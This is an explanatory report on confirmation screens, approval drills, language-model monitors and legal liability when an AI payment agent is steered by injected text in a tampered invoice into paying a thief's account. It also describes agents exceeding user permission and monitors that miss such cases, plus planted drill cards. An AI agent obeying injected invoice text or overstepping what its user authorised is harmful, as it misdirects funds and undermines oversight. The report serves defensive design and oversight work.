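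People rarely notice when an agent they are using has been compromised. *Are You Sure?* gave 303 participants realistic jobs, such as choosing a candidate from a pile of applications, and a compromised agent to help them. Only 8.6% of those who saw a standard notice about AI risks noticed anything odd, compared with 20% of those who saw a warning that stayed on the screen and 25% of those who saw an interactive one. The paper attributes the failures partly to people focusing on whether a task they have handed over is done rather than whether it is safe. Some participants even trusted the agent more after a warning, which they took as a sign of a well-made system.

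IT professionals in that study did no better than other participants, but Haupert and Gabert found that people with a technical background were less likely to fall for an altered transfer. A firm's IT manager may therefore not be its best approver.

A warning can at least make the check easy by telling the clerk what is wrong, which sources to distrust and what to do next. For example, the gate could print: "The firm has never paid this account. The invoice and the agent can't confirm it. Call Harlow Print on the number in the supplier register." A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes, so please review this payment" doesn't tell the clerk what to check. The gate should print the stored phone number below the warning.

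The warning also needs to look as if it comes from somewhere other than the agent. *Who am I Talking to?* (2026) surveyed 4,400 people and then another 3,057 about where elements on a screen came from. Participants were right 55% of the time on a desktop and 53% on a phone, and did better with familiar designs and strong brand cues. People can therefore easily misjudge a small label such as "from the gate". The firm should show every card in the same app with the same layout, and tell its clerks to take questions about a held payment to the supplier or a colleague, never to the agent.

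### Clicking, typing and comparing

If a clerk overlooks a wrong detail and clicks "Approve", the wrong payment goes through. Having the clerk type the details instead can make the same oversight harmless. *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs* (Alhanahnah and Chadwick, 2016) describes a version of the hand-held bank reader, used by many German banks, into which the customer types some of the transfer's details. If malicious software has changed the transfer on its way to the bank, the reader's code doesn't match and the bank cancels the payment. A typing error also cancels the payment, which is annoying but safe. The drawback is that customers have to enter the details twice.

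Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016), in *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, wanted customers to enter payment details only once. The customer types the account and amount into a trusted device, which produces a 16-character code containing both, plus a short signature. The customer then copies the code into the computer. Kiljan and colleagues call the principle "what you enter is what you sign" and point out that it works only when the user supplies the payment details.

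The clerk's agent usually supplies the account digits. If the clerk copies 9032 from the tampered invoice into a device, the typed number matches the agent's call and the payment goes to the thief. Copying the digits from the action card is just as useless. Typing helps only if the number comes from an independent source, such as a signed contract or a call to the supplier. The gate can check known suppliers against the register, so typing is most useful for the 20 or so new payees a month. The card should hide the account number until the clerk has typed it.

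The clerk should also type the whole account number, not just the last four digits. If an attacker changes one randomly chosen digit out of eight, a check of the last four misses the change half the time. European IBANs contain check digits that expose any single wrong digit, but these don't catch a switch to the thief's own account, which has valid check digits.

Having the device read the details aloud may help approvers a little. Alhanahnah and Chadwick had ten students confirm transfers on a simulated device and changed one digit of one account number in each round. Seven missed the change when the device only displayed the details, and four missed it when a voice also read them out. In a larger online test, the researchers changed between one digit and the whole account number. Participants noticed 12% of the changes with the display alone and 33% with speech added. Many probably approved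 without looking, since the researchers discarded over 80% of the 2,249 submissions, so the difference between the two designs is more informative than either rate.

The gate could also show how a payment differs from earlier ones. None of these experiments tested that display directly, but Alzomai and colleagues concluded from their results that people can't reliably check long strings of digits. They proposed having a phone photograph the computer screen and compare the numbers. In 2010, 49 of 60 photographs were good enough. The gate already has both numbers, so it needs no camera. It should still print the full details underneath, because a false account already added to the register would not show up as a difference.

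| Design | If the clerk isn't paying attention | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Click "Approve" | The payment goes through | AlZomai and colleagues: 21% to 61% of altered transfers succeeded |
| Display the details and read them aloud | The payment goes through | Alhanahnah and Chadwick: fewer misses in two weak trials |
| Type the number from an independent source | The payment usually fails | A sound argument, but no trial of users |
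| Put the differences from earlier payments first | The payment goes through | Indirect: people compare long numbers badly |

For known suppliers, the firm should put the differences first and keep the button. For new payees, it should require typing.

### Language models as approvers

A language model doesn't get tired and can review every call. Anthropic tested a separate model that reviews the agent's actions and can block them. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions. Fifteen models also caught nearly all attacks in card experiments by Kodathala and colleagues.

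In Anthropic's design, the checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own words or the documents and web pages the agent has read. A hostile line in an invoice therefore can't reach the checking model directly, and the agent can't give it reasons to approve an action. When Anthropic tried showing it everything, the checking model's results got worse. Kodathala and colleagues found that their models decided almost the same way with or without the agent's explanation on the card, so the card can omit it.

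The checking model also misses errors. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it let 17% through. It wrongly flagged only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting a project's history. The model could make the same error with "pay Harlow Print what we owe them" and accept both invoices for the same reason the agent did.

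A person reviewing after the model may add little. The testers refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the model let through, compared with 13.6% of all the commands, so the ones that got past the model were also harder for people to catch. Together, the model and the testers would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the model alone. A clerk should therefore contribute something the model doesn't have, such as knowledge of which invoice the firm meant to pay or an answer from the supplier.

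For payments and legal steps, a model should be able to add a warning or refuse a call, but never release one that the gate's rules hold for a person. In experiments by Kodathala and colleagues, models gave 33 unusable answers, some because a content filter blocked the reply and others because the model ran out of space. When the gate gets no usable answer, it should treat the call as not approved and pass the card to the clerk. Anthropic's system likewise stops the agent and turns to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

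A model from a different developer may share fewer of the agent's blind spots, but the firm should test this with the same planted errors it uses to test its clerks.

### A drill for approvers

A drill mixes planted cards in with the real ones and records what the approver does. Anthropic's experiment is a good model because the dangerous text appeared where people normally approve things, and approving it had no effect. A firm can run its own version in these steps.

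1. Someone who doesn't approve payments prepares the cards from past payments and contracts. In half of them, they plant an error. In the other half, they make a harmless change that looks a little suspicious.
2. The gate marks each planted card's approval as used before displaying it, so that the clerk's signature can't release any money.
3. The gate adds about ten planted cards a month at random times, including Friday afternoons and the busy days at the end of the month. Nothing on the card sets it apart.
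4. The gate records the decision, the time taken and the reason for any refusal.
5. As soon as the clerk decides or chooses to call the supplier, the gate reveals that the card was a drill and points out the change. This prevents a pointless call to Harlow Print.
6. Every quarter, the firm reviews the misses. If several people miss the same card, the firm changes the card.

| Planted card | Right answer | What it tests |
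|---|---|---|
| Harlow Print, €8,400, account ending 9032 | Refuse | A false account |
| Harlow Paints, €8,400, its own account | Refuse | The wrong supplier |
| Harlow Print, €8,740 for an invoice of €8,470 | Refuse | A wrong amount |
| Renewal with 180 days' notice instead of 30 | Refuse | A changed clause |
| Harlow Print under its full legal name, account ending 4471 | Approve | A harmless difference in the name |
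| Flyer invoice of €1,130 instead of the usual €1,100, within the agreed price | Approve | A harmless difference in the amount |
| Renewal in which only the dates and Harlow Print's postal address change | Approve | A harmless change to a contract |

The harmless cards matter because an approver who refuses everything never misses an error. The firm should record both the share of planted errors that the approver lets through and the share of harmless cards they refuse.

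Some planted errors should come with the gate's warning, to test whether the clerk acts on it. Others should come without one, to test whether the clerk catches errors the code failed to detect. The clerk will probably miss more of those.

Approval time helps explain why clerks miss errors. Participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues took about 23 seconds to review a display of the exact call, so a clerk who usually decides in three seconds is probably not reading it. A clerk who takes a minute and still misses the false account may need a clearer card.

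Drills also affect the miss rate they measure, because they make bad cards much more common. If a firm gets one false account a year, about one card in a thousand is bad. Planting five errors a month raises that to about one in 19. The clerk will probably check more carefully as a result, which is a benefit, but the measured miss rate then applies only while the drills continue.

### What sixty drills can show

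A firm that plants five errors a month runs 60 drills a year. If each drill is an independent test and approvers have a true miss rate of p, the chance that they catch all 60 errors is (1 − p)^60. For p = 4.9%, that chance is about 5%, so a perfect year is still compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 5% at the usual 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of drills gives about the same answer (3/60 = 5%).

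| Misses in 60 planted errors | Miss rate in the drills | Highest true rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 12.4% |

To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the firm would need about 300 planted errors without a miss, which would take five years. A year without a miss is also weak evidence that one approver is better than another, because someone who misses 2% of errors has a 30% chance of catching every planted error that year.

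The 60 drills should cover more than one kind of error. If 20 are false accounts, 20 are wrong amounts and 20 are changed clauses, catching every changed clause is still consistent with a true miss rate as high as about 14% for that kind. Pooling results also hides differences between clerks, since six clerks with ten drills each can have a good average even if one of them hardly reads the cards.

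The same arithmetic applies to false refusals. If the clerk refuses 6 of 60 harmless cards, the measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could be from about 4% to 21%. Ordinary payments look less suspicious than the planted ones, so the clerk will probably refuse fewer of them.

A firm this size can't use drills to choose between two card designs. If one design let 20% of errors through and the other 10%, the firm would need about 200 planted errors for each design, or more than six years of drills, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company that supplies gates to many firms could collect that many in weeks. Language models are much cheaper to test. Kodathala and colleagues paid $8.48 for all the model decisions in their experiment, so a firm can test a model on several hundred different planted cards before relying on it. Repeating one card 300 times would mostly measure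 the model's answer to that card.

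## Who bears the loss when a confirmed payment is wrong

Even a well-trained clerk will sometimes approve a payment to a fraudulent account, and once the thief has emptied it, someone has to bear the loss. The first question in payment law is usually whether the payer authorised the payment. A recorded confirmation is good evidence of authorisation, but it is less conclusive than it seems.

### What the record proves

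Suppose the clerk approved €8,400 to the account ending 9032 on a phone, and the gate kept the signed approval. The signature proves that the key on the clerk's phone was used to approve a call with exactly those fields. The enrolment record connects the key to the clerk, and the fingerprint check makes it likely that the clerk was holding the phone. None of this shows that the clerk read the account number or understood the warning next to it. The mistaken approvals in AlZomai and colleagues' simulated bank would look the same in a log as careful ones.

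The signature also does not fully record what the clerk saw, because it covers the call but not the card. To show later what the clerk could have noticed, the firm should store the card's full text, including the warnings, and add a digest of that text to what the phone signs.

A "yes" in the agent's chat is weaker evidence, because the agent wrote the question and its vendor may hold the only log. It shows that the clerk agreed to pay Harlow Print €8,400, but not that the clerk agreed to pay account 9032. That could help the firm if it has to argue that it never approved the account.

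### Three versions of the same loss

In each version below, the tampered invoice leads the agent to send €8,400 to account 9032, and the thief withdraws the money before anyone notices.

- Without confirmation, the agent sends the order with the firm's credentials and asks nobody.
- With confirmation in the chat, the agent asks whether to pay Harlow Print's brochure invoice of €8,400, and the clerk says yes.
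- With confirmation on a separate device, the clerk's phone shows the full account number and a warning that the firm has never paid it. The clerk approves anyway.

All three versions assume that the bank doesn't ask for its own approval, which European rules allow it to skip for some dedicated business payment systems. If the bank's app had shown the full account number and the clerk had approved it there, the first two versions would in effect be the same as the third.

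### Business payments in the United States

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the US states have enacted, covers wire transfers and similar payments by businesses. It relies on a security procedure, a method the bank and the customer have agreed on for checking that an order is genuine. If the firm were American, a court would work through four steps.

1. If the firm authorised the order under the ordinary law of agency, the firm bears the loss.
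2. If it didn't, the order still counts as the firm's when the security procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and the firm's written instructions.
3. The firm can still escape by proving that nobody it had entrusted with payments caused the order, and that nobody got into its payment systems or obtained the means to pass the check from a source it controls.
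4. If the bank fails at step 2 or the firm succeeds at step 3, the bank refunds the money.

The firm would probably lose in all three versions. It gave the agent its credentials, so the order may count as authorised at step 1. If it doesn't, the proof in step 3 is very hard, however careful the firm was, because the thief reached the bank through the firm's own agent.

The judge decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable, based on the size and frequency of the customer's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar customers use. But if a firm turned down the bank's phone approval so that its agent could work uninterrupted, and agreed in writing to be bound by orders sent under the weaker method, the law treats the weaker method as commercially reasonable.

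The clerk's approval in the firm's own system therefore does little to support a claim against the bank unless the bank has agreed to check it. A firm could ask the bank to require the clerk's signature on every order, or instruct it in writing to call a stored number before paying a new account. If the bank then paid account 9032 without calling, the firm would have a much stronger claim.

A lawsuit against the bank that receives the money is hard to win. In *Studco v. 1st Advantage*, a manufacturer sent more than $550,000 to a thief's account after false emails announced a supplier's new bank details. A federal appeals court ruled against the manufacturer in 2025, because a bank may rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the name on the payment belongs to someone else.

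### Consumers in the United States

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, protects only consumers, so the firm can't use it. A consumer whose agent pays a plumber's tampered bill from a bank account can use it if the transfer was unauthorised, meaning that someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The consumer loses at most $50 if they report a lost or stolen card or login within two business days of learning about it, and up to $500 if they report it later. Losses can be higher if they ignore a bank statement for more than 60 days. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised, and the consumer's carelessness doesn't raise the limits.

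Under one exception that is hard to apply to agents, if the consumer gave someone else the card or login, that person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise. An agent with the consumer's login is much like a friend who has borrowed the card. But Regulation E's official commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief got the login by fraud. A thief who steers the agent with hidden text uses the login without ever having it, so the transfer could arguably count as either authorised or unauthorised. In the third version, the consumer personally approved the false account and would probably bear the loss, because the regulation doesn't generally cover people who were tricked into sending money themselves.

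Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) quotes Congressman Bill Foster, who worried in June about whether there is enough legal certainty for payments that go wrong because of something an agent did.

### The European Union

Under the EU's current payment directive, PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, according to the law firm Ashurst. The lawyers Zammit and Savona write that the payer's bank generally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the payer was grossly negligent. The law firm Osborne Clarke finds no special rules for payments by agents. It expects disputes to focus increasingly on whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it.

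The coming Payment Services Regulation is more detailed. Under the April text from the Council of the EU, a payment is not authorised if it was "initiated or modified by a third party" without the user's consent. The firm could argue that the thief modified its payment by changing the payee. The bank could reply that the thief modified only an invoice, and that the firm's software chose the payee. A firm whose human clerk pays a forged invoice has normally authorised the payment. A court would have to decide whether the agent is more like a hacked computer or a deceived employee.

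According to DIGITALEUROPE's *PSR* (2024), the European Parliament proposed that permission should involve the payer's intention based on full knowledge of the relevant facts, including the recipient. That definition would have helped the clerk, who said yes in the chat without knowing that the money would go to 9032. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, objected that it made authorisation subjective. The April text drops the proposal and instead calls for courts to consider the conditions in which the customer consented.

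The bank must prove that the payment was authorised, and a successful login or security check won't necessarily be enough. Before deciding against a customer, the bank must invite them to explain what happened, and a stored instruction and action card would be useful then. If a thief used stolen credentials, a customer who could have noticed the theft bears at most €50 of the loss, unless they committed fraud or were grossly negligent.

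Gross negligence means a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a card's PIN in plain view beside the card. Giving an agent the password and PIN for the firm's bank account might qualify. It would help the firm's case that prompt injection is new and complicated, but ignoring a specific warning from the bank would count against the firm. Negligence matters here only if the payment was unauthorised, so if a court finds that the firm consented, the firm can lose even if it was careful.

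Businesses can also get less protection than consumers, because a bank and a business customer may agree to drop the rules on proof and the €50 limit. A firm should look for such a clause in its bank contract before it connects an agent.

The firm's best claim may be that the bank failed to check the payee's name, rather than that the firm never consented to the payment. If the money went astray because of that failure, the bank must refund it. The rules on euro transfers already contain a similar duty, and the April text doesn't list this refund among the protections that a business can waive. The firm has no such claim if the bank warned of a mismatch and the clerk paid anyway, or if the firm had opted out of checks on its payment packages.

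The firm may also have a claim against the agent's vendor. Under the April text, a licensed company that starts payments from customers' accounts must not change the payee or the amount. The firm's bank would first refund an unauthorised payment, then recover the money from the vendor if the vendor was liable. Ashurst asks whether a company that operates a payment agent needs such a licence. If it doesn't, the firm has to rely on its contract with the vendor.

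The regulation's new refund right for tricked payers wouldn't cover the Harlow Print case. It protects consumers deceived by a fraudster posing as their own bank, provided they promptly tell the bank and the police. Investment, romance and fake police officer scams fall outside it, according to The Paypers. In the case where a two-cent transfer led a bank's assistant to produce phishing messages, a customer who made payments as the false message instructed might well qualify, because the message appeared in the bank's own app.

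None of these rules apply yet. The Paypers expects the main refund rules to start between November 2028 and January 2029 if they are published on schedule, and the new liability rules for name checks about six months later. Parliament can still reject or amend the text, but only with an absolute majority of its members.

### The United Kingdom

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse victims who were deceived into sending money through the main domestic bank transfer systems, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The scheme covers consumers, charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff. The bank can refuse if it proves the customer was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a specific warning.

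Eligible payers can still claim after approving the false account, because the scheme is meant for payments that people approved under a false belief. The case without confirmation is the hardest to fit into the scheme, since the thief deceived only the agent and a bank could argue that nobody tricked the customer. The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that, without guidance on agents, regulators might reason by analogy from this kind of fraud.

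The scheme doesn't cover mistakes. If an agent misreads an update and pays a genuine invoice twice, there is no fraudster, and the customer has to ask the supplier to return the extra payment. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), from the law firm Ashfords, gives this as an example of a failure that existing categories handle badly. In July 2026 the government asked whether its rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need to change for agents. The Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, also named consent, disputes and liability among the biggest issues.

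### Where the law is settled

The table shows who would probably bear the loss in the three versions. The row for US consumers replaces the firm with the plumber's customer, and the last row assumes that the UK scheme covers the payer.

| Rules | No confirmation | "Yes" in the chat | False account approved on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US business transfers | The firm, if the bank followed a reasonable agreed procedure | The firm, on the same condition | The firm |
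| US consumer transfers | Unsettled | Unsettled | Probably the consumer |
| EU, April text | Unsettled | Unsettled, though the chat log helps the firm | Probably the firm, unless the bank failed to check the name |
| UK reimbursement | Unsettled | Probably the banks | The banks, unless the payer was grossly negligent |

The two extreme cases are fairly clear. A criminal who steals a consumer's login and uses it directly has made an unauthorised payment, even if an AI agent was involved at some other point. At the other extreme, an agent that misunderstands the clerk and pays both Harlow Print invoices has paid a real supplier. The bank owes nothing, and the firm has only paid €4,800 three weeks early.

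The uncertain cases are those where an agent stays within a broad permission but does something the user didn't expect. Ashfords argues that making users bear every such loss would make agent services hard to trust, while making providers bear them all could make useful automation uneconomic.

### What banks and card companies proposed in 2026

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published principles for shopping by AI agents. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that the banks warned of "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" and of dispute processes that leave out some of the companies involved. Their worries include agents that type customers' card details straight into websites or steer users to payment methods with weaker protection. The Straits Times' *AI shopping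 bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* reports that the banks want to discuss with policymakers a duty to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction.

Banks have an interest in this argument, because they usually refund the customer first and gain if technology companies and shops have to join the dispute. The argument is still fair, because the bank sees only the payment order, while others hold the customer's instruction, the agent's log and the shop's page.

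American Express made a more concrete offer in April, when it announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection. It will protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error if the agent is registered with American Express and sends it the customer's authenticated purchase intent, a signed-off record of what the customer asked for. Kiplinger describes the protection as already available, but the company's release is in the future tense. In October, American Express's framework for recording intent had no live integrations, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

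The published terms require customers to try returning the purchase to the shop first where possible, and claims may fail if the request was subjective, such as "best" or "really nice". The terms may therefore exclude a claim over the "quiet hotel room" in Tearsheet's example. An order for 1,000 brochures instead of 100 from Harlow Print's online shop would support a much stronger claim, because the quantity is in the record.

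According to Mușat (2026), in *American Express's ACE Developer Kit*, American Express would treat a purchase by a compromised agent, such as one following an injected instruction, as fraud and not as agent error, so its existing fraud rules would apply. The company told Mușat that it is adding to those rules without redefining who is liable. The cover also does not apply to bank transfers, which is how the firm paid the tampered invoice.

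### What AP2's records can settle

AP2, in which users sign mandates that limit what an agent may buy, produces better evidence than most systems. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel gives an example of the evidence that is often missing. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records can be accurate without anything connecting the charge to the task.

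Luitel sets out five requirements for closing the gap:

- a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task;
- limits specific to that task;
- links between the records of the different companies;
- a check before each action;
- records that reveal any later change.

AP2's mandates can show what each participant received, but according to one article's headline, the protocol is no help when an agent buys something the user didn't approve.

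In some cases, the records do show who was at fault. If the clerk signed a mandate with a limit of €8,000 and Harlow Print's shop accepted an order for €8,400, the mandate shows that the shop should have refused. If the order is within the limits but isn't what the clerk wanted, the records show only that every company followed the protocol, and the parties still need a contract or a law to decide who pays. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. As Luitel points out, it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence that covers all the companies.

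### Do confirmation screens mainly move liability to users?

Critics suspect that companies add confirmation screens to protect themselves. Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-verification company Nametag, told Kiplinger that banks treat whatever an authorised agent does as the user's responsibility, and called this "the new refund trap". A signed approval further strengthens the bank's position. But people miss many errors, so the payer may have signed for something they never really decided to do.

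How much a payer gains or loses from a confirmation screen depends on how much protection they had without it. Let s be the share of a fraudulent payment that the payer would bear without the screen, and q the share of fraudulent payments that the payer approves despite the screen. If approval always makes the payer liable for the full amount, the screen benefits the payer only if q is less than s.

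An American firm that would have borne the whole loss anyway (s = 1) gains from almost any screen. If 20% of false payments get through, its average loss per attempted €8,400 fraud falls to €1,680. For a consumer whose bank would have refunded everything except €50, s is about 0.6%. The same screen cuts the total loss by 80% but raises the consumer's average loss from €50 to €1,680. The objection is therefore right about well-protected consumers and mostly wrong about businesses.

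Without a record, neither side can show what they agreed. ConsumerAffairs advises shoppers to keep their instructions, spending limits and approvals because these could help explain a disputed payment. A record can also work against the bank or the vendor. If the clerk's phone signed a payment to account 4471 and the bank received an order to pay account 9032, the signature is the firm's best proof that somebody changed the payment afterwards.

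Both arguments can be right if the law treats an approval as evidence but doesn't let it settle who bears the loss. The EU's April text does this for consumers, since a completed security check doesn't by itself prove consent. The law could reasonably go further and count an approval against the payer only to the extent that the display gave them a fair chance to spot the error. If the display showed only "Harlow Print, €8,400", the approval would carry little weight in a dispute about the account number. It would carry a lot if the payer had approved after a specific warning.

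Until courts or regulators decide, the answer will depend largely on the firm's contracts. Ashfords warns that the agent's vendor, the payment company, the bank and the shop may each describe itself as a limited intermediary, leaving the customer with nobody to turn to. Before its agent makes a payment, the firm should get written answers from its vendor about who pays if injected text redirects a transfer, who must test the agent after a model update, and who keeps the record of each decision. The firm should also keep its own copy of the clerk's instruction, the card with its warnings, the signed approval and the result of the bank's name check. These records contain sensitive details about suppliers and spending, so the firm should limit who can read them and block the agent's access. It should keep them for at least as long as a payment can be disputed, which for consumers under the April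 text is up to 18 months.
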